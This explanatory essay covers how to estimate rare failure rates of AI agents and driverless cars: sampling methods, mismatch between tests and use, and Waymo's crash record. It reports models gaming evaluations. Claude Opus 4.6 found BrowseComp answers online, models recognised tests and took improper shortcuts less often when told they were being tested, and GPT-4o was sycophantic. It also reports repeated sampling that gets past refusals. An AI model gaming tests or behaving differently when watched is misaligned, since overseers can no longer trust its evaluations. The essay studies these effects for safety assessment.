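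Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They later found a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one, and estimate that without those differences, the largest error for this model would have been a factor of about 2.5.

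Better simulation wouldn't remove the sampling limit, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Direct testing is inefficient when failures are rare, because almost every test passes. Importance sampling tests more of the cases most likely to fail, then corrects for their larger share of the test. Suppose that 1 percent of refund requests involve split payments, that the agent fails on one in 100 of these, and that it almost never fails on anything else. Its overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary tests would produce about one failure, which is too few for a good estimate. If half of the 10,000 tests involve split payments instead, about 50 should fail. Split payments are now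 50 times as common as in real life, so each of these failures counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is still about one in 10,000, but much more precise.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the agent also fails on one in 10,000 of the other requests, the true failure rate is nearly twice as high. But the 5,000 tests of those requests would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no failures, in which case the shop would get a precise estimate that is only about half the true rate.

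*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the risky inputs automatically. The researchers gave three small language models simple maths problems with varying names and numbers. Failures were often highly concentrated on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate, but in many others only two to five times fewer.

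The title refers to 99.999 percent reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the failure rates that the method measured precisely were mostly above one in 10,000. The method also needs some failures to work, so where a model made no mistakes in a million runs, Kim and colleagues used an ordinary statistical bound instead. At 99 percent confidence, that bound was about one failure in 190,000.

Other researchers have applied importance sampling to a model's responses instead of its inputs. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone repeats it often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests on a single attempt, and to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts.

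Researchers estimated the probability of rare misbehavior by sampling from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weighting each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But each estimate applies only to the exact wording of one request, and an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

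Testers can instead split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a response of more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces more than 2,000, and so on for six steps. The final event has a probability of one in a million, but testers never have to estimate anything rarer than one in ten. For each new step, they make prompts by slightly changing the ones that passed the previous step.

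*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used this approach to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. Some estimates needed as few as 200 runs. Because the prompts came from an artificial distribution, the paper presents its results as comparisons between models, not as rates in real use.

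Splitting also needs failures that come in degrees. It could work for refunds that are too large, since a $10 overpayment is a step towards a $10,000 one. It is harder to apply when a failure either happens or doesn't, such as sending bank details to a stranger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting for specific harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper warns that an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high can waste auditors' time.

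The remaining method extrapolates from the riskiest cases in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured the probability that each request in a set would produce a harmful response. The highest probability in the set rose predictably as they added requests, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86 percent of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecast was too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

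An error of that size might be acceptable if the forecast is far below the limit. If a shop can tolerate one leak in a million requests and the forecast is one in a billion, a true rate a hundred times higher than forecast would still be only a tenth of the limit. But Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original test, and assumed that the larger set contained the same kinds of requests. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but it was impractical for them to run the millions or billions of requests needed to check.

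## Whether test results hold in real use

Suppose the refund agent handles 3,000 test requests without a failure. By the 3/p rule, the shop can claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests like those in the test. To extend that claim to real customers' requests, the shop has to assume that the test requests resemble them, that the agent doesn't change, that its failures are independent and that the test was graded correctly. It also has to assume that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Each of these assumptions is harder to defend for AI than for most machines.

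### Tests that don't match use

Wiesbrock illustrates the first assumption with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs, and its developer has promised a German customer 90 percent accuracy overall. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94 percent. A second tester reverses the proportions and measures 86 percent. Both measurements are correct, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the customer will get 90.7 percent.

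Either tester could have found the right figure by reweighting the results to match the real mix, but only if they knew which categories matter and how common each one is. With a learned system, the category that matters may be one that nobody thought to count. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognize cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test made up only of farm photographs would not reveal this, however many it contained.

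Results may also fail to carry over between tasks that look alike. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many of their tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem. Anyone who had tested the AI only on the other tasks would have expected it to help with that one too.

The answers to published tests can also leak. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to such benchmarks spread through academic papers and blog posts, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and obtained its answers. A customer's question has no answer key to find, so scores earned this way overstate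 how well the model will do in real use.

### Updates and new surroundings

Scorzato points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that an update, like a repair, can make earlier test results irrelevant. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the new version agreed with users too readily. Konrad and colleagues cite this as evidence that such faults reach the public as well as appearing in laboratories.

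Frequent updates also limit what a shop can learn from its own records. A shop with 1,000 requests a month needs three months without a failure to support a claim that the model fails no more than once in 1,000 requests. If the developer replaces the model every two months, the shop never has three months of records on the same model.

Even if the system stays the same, its surroundings can change. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* describes the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included modules that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software had set aside for it, and the guidance system failed. The engineers could have found this fault by checking one line of code against the new flight path. If a shop moves its refund agent from clothing to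 electronics, there is no comparable line of code to check.

### One flaw in every copy

Thousands of shops may run copies of the same model, so they would all share any flaw in it. Durán gives the example of face-recognition software that has to process faces in surgical masks for the first time in a pandemic. Every copy would start to misidentify people at about the same time.

The 3/p rule can miss this kind of failure. Suppose a refund agent handles a million requests a day and almost never fails. But on one day in 1,000, a payment company changes its codes, and the agent gets one refund in ten wrong until someone notices that evening. It makes 100,000 errors that day, which brings its long-run failure rate to one in 10,000. A developer who runs 3 million tests in one afternoon has a 99.9 percent chance of picking an ordinary day, and would then claim a failure rate below one in a million.

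More tests that afternoon wouldn't help, because they would all sample the same day. The developer would have to test on about 3,000 different days to have a 95 percent chance of including one when the codes change. The developer could instead simulate the change, but only if someone has thought of it in advance.

### Errors in the answer key

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. An agent that handled all 50 customers correctly could therefore have lost marks on almost half of them. Developers tend to find errors like these when they investigate their agents' failures. Fewer people check passes, so an answer key that accepts a wrong refund may go uncorrected for much longer.

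Human graders have a different weakness, since training a model on their preferences can make its wrong answers more convincing to them, according to research that Konrad and colleagues cite. If training rewards whatever graders approve of, it also rewards failures they can't detect, and these will make up a growing share of the failures that remain.

### Models that recognize tests

The fifth assumption is that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Engineers rarely have to worry about this with a valve or a flight controller, but language models can often tell a test from real use. Researchers have measured this ability by asking the models, reading what they write and examining their internal states.

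In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413 records) or real use (333). They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

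Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not check for one unprompted. They also acknowledge that the models might not answer honestly and that public conversations may differ from a company's real traffic.

Models mention tests much less often when nobody asks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 15 models and found that 11 of them treated the task as a test less than 5 percent of the time in every condition. Rates vary widely between studies, and several have risen. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described a rise from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a finding by a lab called Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing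 tests to recognizing them nearly as often as US models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of recognition. Yet for all six, a simple statistical classifier could tell tests from ordinary conversations using the model's internal activity. The two measures of recognition were only weakly correlated across prompts, with a correlation below 0.19.

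Anthropic also examines its models' internals. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The share was 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These audits put models in unusual situations, so the figures don't apply to a routine refund test.

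Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a test that tempted models to take an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when told that the test measured behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

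OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested.

If the agent's failures rose from tests to real use by the same factor as Fable 5.2's shortcuts, a measured rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one in 200 with customers. But that factor can apply only to failures the agent could have avoided by choosing differently. An agent that misreads a blurred receipt will also misread it in a test. An agent's ability to recognize tests therefore casts more doubt on claims about its honesty or obedience than on claims about its ordinary mistakes.

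Testers can't correct for the effect because they don't know its size or direction. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of either for Mythos 5.2. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model referred to being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

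### Whether statistics can justify trust

A tester can check some of these assumptions, but each check relies on further assumptions. Scorzato argues that this is true of all science. Infinitely many theories fit any amount of data, and they predict different results for the next case. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before they found conditions in which the laws fail. Every error estimate therefore rests on assumptions that data alone can't justify.

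According to Scorzato, AI differs from physics in how many assumptions it needs. A physical theory uses a few equations to explain a wide range of phenomena, so scientists in many fields check the same equations. Nobody has found a short list of rules that determines what a neural network will do. A full statement of its assumptions has to include either its billions of parameters or its training data and starting values, and no human can review either set. Scientists also estimate uncertainty by comparing a model with its serious rivals, but a neural network's serious rivals are very hard to identify.

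Scorzato concludes that interpretability is a precondition for any plausible estimate of reliability. Interpretability in this sense requires a set of assumptions short enough for people to state and examine. It doesn't require anyone to follow each step of a computation, which no physicist can do for a large simulation either.

Scorzato's objection is weaker against testing than it first appears, because it applies to generalizing from past requests to future ones, not to the 3/p rule itself. The rule requires no assumptions about how an agent works. If the shop could draw its test requests at random from all the requests it will ever receive, the bound would hold for a system of any complexity. But the shop can only sample past requests. To apply the result to next year's requests, it needs a reason to believe that the differences won't matter, and nobody knows which differences matter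 for a neural network.

Durán defends a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People who rely on the process need grounds for thinking it reliable, but they don't have to understand it. Durán looks for those grounds in technical checks, the scientific ideas built into the system, and scrutiny by other people, for example through clinical trials.

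Durán also thinks a good record isn't enough. He discusses a program that claimed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. It contained no theory of crime, and almost all its accuracy came from matching facial traits between two sets of pictures. Durán and Scorzato therefore agree that statistics need other support. Scorzato wants a set of assumptions simple enough to examine, while Durán thinks sound methods and outside criticism can be enough support, even if the system remains opaque.

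The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that reliabilism gives too little weight to rare, egregious errors. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record in criminal cases and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Its success rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys thinks one such error can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

Setting separate limits for different kinds of failure answers much of this objection. Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's bank details to a stranger in its first 10,000 requests. That is well within an overall limit of one failure in 1,000. But if the limit for leaks is one in a million, an agent that met it would have at most a 1 percent chance of leaking anything in 10,000 requests. The leak is therefore strong evidence that the agent exceeds that limit.

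Durán instead asks whether the error was random or systematic. If it was random, people can go on trusting the system. If it recurs on a rerun under the same conditions, it is probably systematic. This test works less well for language models, whose outputs vary from run to run. If a flaw makes an agent mishandle a particular request one time in ten, a single rerun will succeed 90 percent of the time, making the flaw look like a random error.

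For systematic errors, Durán recommends suspending trust in a system while conditions differ from those in which that trust was established, and adopting better grounds for trust when they become available. But some errors occur because nobody thought of the check that would have caught them. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes that doctors and other experts question such results. This helps the next patient, but a hospital can't use it to find the missing checks before deployment.

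### Whether understanding should come before deployment

Konrad and colleagues argue that deployment need not wait for interpretability. They accept that evidence about a model's internal workings is useful, but call it a fallacy to make it the decisive condition. Patients let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains reach decisions, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, and the power of courts and medical boards to act when something goes wrong.

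Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal state much better than its output reflected them, with a gap of 53 percentage points.

They propose six conditions for each use of a model, in place of interpretability. The use must have a defined scope, and someone independent must be able to check the outputs. The operator must monitor results, name who is responsible, let affected people appeal and be ready to withdraw the system. Failing any one condition blocks a high-stakes use.

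The surgeon comparison is limited because a surgeon who can do a difficult operation can almost certainly do an easy one, while a model's abilities are much less even. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that each approval should cover only one use. Their six conditions also cover only whether each safeguard exists, so an agent could meet them all and still fail on one request in 20. They say an institution may consider a deployment that meets the conditions but doesn't have to approve it. The institution still needs a figure for the failure rate.

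Monitoring is often the weakest safeguard in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. The documents for only 62 of them included a plan to study the device after release.

The possibility that models recognize tests is a better argument for interpretability research than the general wish to understand them. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, repeating detectable tests won't reveal the difference. Records from real use might reveal it, but only after deployment. Evidence from inside the model could in principle come earlier, and Konrad and colleagues agree that it is probably the most direct way to detect deceptive goals. But the internal signals that Heidari and colleagues measured were a poor match for what the models wrote, so current methods aren't ready to decide the matter alone.

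Nguyen compares AI with medicine, which also gets reliable results from treatments that doctors only partly understand. But AI developers can train a system directly on the measures they use to judge it, which medical researchers can't do for practical and ethical reasons. A high score is therefore weaker evidence in AI than in medicine, because training may have improved the score more than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Nguyen thinks benchmark results can take the field a long way towards more capable systems, but that preventing catastrophic harm requires knowing whether a system will keep its intended objectives outside its training conditions.

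### A drug and a general-purpose model

Suppose a new drug prevents migraines and nobody knows how. In a trial, 3,000 patients take it and none has a serious reaction, which supports a rate of serious reactions below one in 1,000. The assumptions behind that figure are fairly easy to defend. Every pill contains the same molecule, and next year's pills will too. Human bodies change slowly, and doctors can restrict the drug to patients like those in the trial. One patient's reaction doesn't cause another's, and the drug can't detect that it is in a trial. Durán's view seems right here, and doctors can reasonably prescribe the drug without knowing how it works.

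Knowing how a drug works is more useful when doctors consider patients unlike those in the trial. Durán discusses baricitinib, an arthritis drug that an AI system from BenevolentAI identified as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The drug dampens part of the body's antiviral response. A doctor who knows this can predict that patients with weak immune systems will be at greater risk from other viruses, even if no trial has included such patients.

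A general-purpose model receives new kinds of requests every day. If 2 percent of its requests are of kinds that no test covered, a model with a perfect test score could still fail on all of them, which would be one in every 50 requests overall.

A reliabilist can reply that the handling of unfamiliar tasks can also be tested. If the model correctly handles the first request of each of 300 new kinds, the 3/p rule supports a failure rate below one in 100 on new kinds of request. These make up 2 percent of all requests, so they would add less than one failure in 5,000 to the overall rate.

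That reply is good as long as future surprises resemble past ones. It fails when a shop that trusts its refund agent also asks it to investigate fraud, and a good record makes such requests more likely. To predict how the agent will do in the new job, the shop would need the kind of knowledge Scorzato asks for. But Nguyen reports that researchers have no reliable general way even to tell which inputs differ too much from a network's training data. Until they have one, the shop can make its agent more like the drug by limiting it to refunds and continuing to use the version it tested.

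## How driverless cars combine evidence from before and after release

A driverless car falls between the migraine drug and the general-purpose model. Its maker keeps changing its partly learned software, but the car does one job in a few chosen cities, and other people notice the damage from its worst failures. Operators in the United States have also had to report their crashes for years, so driverless cars have a more detailed public record of failures in use than any other AI system.

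### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), they used the 2013 US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, which divides 3 by the death rate, the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years.

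Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its crash totals but doesn't publish them as a separate category, because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

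### What the miles support so far

For less severe crashes, Waymo's driving record is already long enough to compare with that of human drivers. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and counts them regardless of fault. It compares them with crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most, since denser districts tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of these are never reported to the police.

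| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's totals imply about 183 injury crashes, 80 airbag crashes and three serious ones. The ranges in the last column reflect only random variation in those three counts. Random variation in the human rates adds little uncertainty, because those rates are based on billions of miles. The adjustment for unreported crashes is a bigger source of uncertainty, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

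For the five areas together, the miles therefore support a strong claim about injuries and a less precise one about serious injuries, but they support much weaker claims about any one area. For example, Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two over that distance, and would have none about 15 percent of the time.

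An earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections among its results.

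The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, made an independent comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the reduction is between roughly 59 and 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

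The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. These two kinds of collision now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Some of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of crashes across several driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the crashes with human drivers. For driverless cars with a passenger aboard, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted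 for about 42 percent of the gap.

Jang's figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Injury crashes involving pedestrians are down 93 percent, and an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one can. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better than they should, but they can't account for most of the reduction.

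### Starting from a partial belief

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. For example, the car might have a separate subsystem that brings it to a safe stop, and that subsystem might be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when the data contain few failures or none, the invented details can determine the result.

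Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief before the test, such as 90 percent confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Infinitely many complete priors fit that belief. The method reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's question. The assessor holds the 90 percent belief above and wants to be 95 percent confident that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. If the test produces no deaths, the most pessimistic prior includes only two possibilities. It assigns 90 percent probability to a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, the least safe car that the belief allows. It assigns the other 10 percent to a car very slightly deadlier than human drivers, because that is the unacceptable car most likely to pass the test.

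The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is acceptable, and needs to reach 19 to 1. The safer car has a 99 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the deadlier one has a 47 percent chance. The safer car is 2.1 times as likely to achieve that record, so a car that achieves it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The assessor needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

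If θ is the assessor's initial confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the human rate, the distance for 95 percent confidence is

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

An assessor with 10 percent initial confidence would need 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure, while one who starts with the required 95 percent would need none. In the 69-million-mile example, the test raises confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, so most of the confidence comes from the initial belief, as Littlewood and Strigini found for other systems. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor's belief gives no reason to expect anything better.

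RAND's 95 percent also means that a car deadlier than human drivers would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, whereas the Bayesian 95 percent means that the car has at least a 95 percent chance of being acceptable, provided the assessor's initial belief was sound.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing that belief on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. That is a reasonable basis for confidence in a simple emergency-stop system, but learned driving software has a much shorter history.

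If someone dies during the test, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles with the same 90 percent belief, while RAND's method would require only 435 million. Zhao and colleagues allow for cars so safe that they kill someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles, and after a death the most pessimistic prior assigns the 90 percent to a car that safe. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that the car is the deadlier one, and an assumption that seems generous can lead to the strictest requirement.

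### When the records leave out details

That makes missing data hard to handle cautiously. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes, for example by braking. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. In the paper's example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A coarser log would show only that there were four failures, so the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four.

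An assessor who reads such a log pessimistically can still end up overconfident. Salako and Muhammad found that even conservative use of coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. This may be partly because, as with the single death, the reading that sounds worst isn't necessarily the one that reduces confidence most.

If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, even a detailed log can't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor hadn't braked, and Salako and Muhammad's method assumes that this reconstruction is correct.

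The federal crash reports are much coarser than these logs. IIHS had to remove hundreds of redundant records, then discard about a quarter of the reported crashes for reasons such as the automation being off or no real crash having taken place. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Companies also record the same fact in different ways. Jang found that searching for the most obvious code for a car with no driver returned 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company, because Cruise used a different code.

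Jang used a language model to judge from the operators' written accounts whether each crash was serious enough for a police report. The model wrongly judged that 18 percent of the crashes with an airbag deployment weren't serious enough, because the accounts never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues had people read the accounts instead, but warn that this can't continue as fleets grow.

### The safety case

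Someone still has to decide whether all this evidence is enough to release a car. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can challenge them. It states a claim, argues for it and supports each step of the argument with evidence. It also addresses what safety engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine part of the case.

Waymo's main claim is that its cars can drive without a human and without unreasonable risk. To support it, the company breaks down possible hazards, sets criteria for acceptable performance and checks each new version of the system against those criteria before release. The evidence covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company runs its fleet.

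As part of such a case, a company might claim that its car will rarely injure pedestrians who step out from between parked cars. It would argue that the car slows down where parked vehicles block its view, detects a person as soon as one appears, and can then stop in time. Brake tests support the last step, while simulations and supervised driving support the other two. A critic might object that real children move less predictably than simulated ones. The company could compare the simulation with recordings of real children, or narrow the claim by keeping its cars off streets near schools at certain hours. If it does neither, the objection weakens the claim.

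Experience after release can then resolve some of the doubts. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. That is good evidence that the cars had no serious weakness around pedestrians overall, although it doesn't show how safe they are around children in particular.

A safety case is also a natural source of the initial confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires, but turning a long argument into a figure such as 90 percent takes judgement. A company that writes its own case has an interest in a high figure and may overlook doubts that an outsider would raise. Crash records are a useful check on both problems.

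### Whether reliability can be learned only in use

Some people argue that testing can never establish how reliable a driverless car is, so the only way to find out is to release it carefully and count its failures. Waymo's history supports much of this argument. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and 10 billion in simulation. Human drivers would average only about four serious crashes in 20 million miles, so even a record with none would have been modest evidence about serious injuries. Where a safety driver was ready to take over, the results measured the car and the driver together.

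Researchers had looked for a faster measure in disengagements, when control passes from the car to the safety driver, because these are much more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found that the forecasts could help a company plan its tests. They warn against using the trend to judge safety, because disengagements may also fall as safety drivers come to trust the car and intervene less. A company could also work on reducing disengagements without making the car any safer.

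Simulation can begin with the worst cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the crashes all came from human driving, so the simulation couldn't reveal a new kind of crash that only driverless cars cause. It also depended on assumptions about how the other driver would react. Service in real traffic exposes the software to real reactions and to any new kinds of crash.

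Use can reveal how often rare failures occur, but the decision to allow the first driverless mile can rest only on earlier evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that combines evidence from before and after release. A company starts with a small release, and each period without failures supports a conservative prediction for a further period. The evidence from before release then has to justify only that first small release.

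### Who bore the risk

Pedestrians and other drivers took part in this experiment without agreeing to it. Waymo's best response to that objection is its estimate that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. If that is right, the cars made the public safer, though nobody could have known at the start that they would.

The more severe the type of failure, the longer the public is exposed to it before driving data can show that the risk is low. A fleet that never crashed would have to drive about 800,000 miles to show that it causes injuries less often than human drivers. It would take 14 million miles to show the same for serious injuries, and about 275 million for deaths.

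*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* cites Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, which notes that Waymo's entire driving history amounts to about 0.004 percent of the miles Americans drive in a year. A sample's precision depends on how many crashes it contains, not on its share of all driving, so this is a better objection to extending the results to new places than to the statistics themselves. The cities in Waymo's comparison have no appreciable snowfall, and the figures exclude freeways.

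### Changes to the software

Waymo pools its results across all versions of its software and hardware. It explains that dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison, and that researchers do the same when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled rate is reasonable evidence about whether Waymo's programme has reduced crashes so far, but weaker evidence about the safety of the current version.

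Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and an update doubles its crash rate. Injury crashes would rise from about 2.7 to 5.4 a week, which the company could notice within a month or two. Serious crashes would go from about one every 23 weeks to one every 11, and the company could need years to be confident that the rate had changed. It therefore has to judge each update mainly on evidence from before its release. Zhao and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference to use a car's record from before an update or a move to a different environment. To use this method, the assessor also has to state and defend a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

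### From city streets to refund requests

A language-model agent can't be limited to familiar requests the way a driverless car can be limited to a fixed set of roads. Waymo can decide not to operate in snow, but a shop can't prevent customers from phrasing a request in a new way. It is also harder to compare an agent with the people who do the same job, because few shops know how often their staff send a refund to the wrong account, whereas states have decades of police records on human drivers.

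An agent's failures are also easier to miss than a car's. Someone usually notices a crash, and until a rule change in 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Nobody has to report a wrong refund, and a customer who receives too much money may say nothing. A customer who is wrongly refused may believe the agent.

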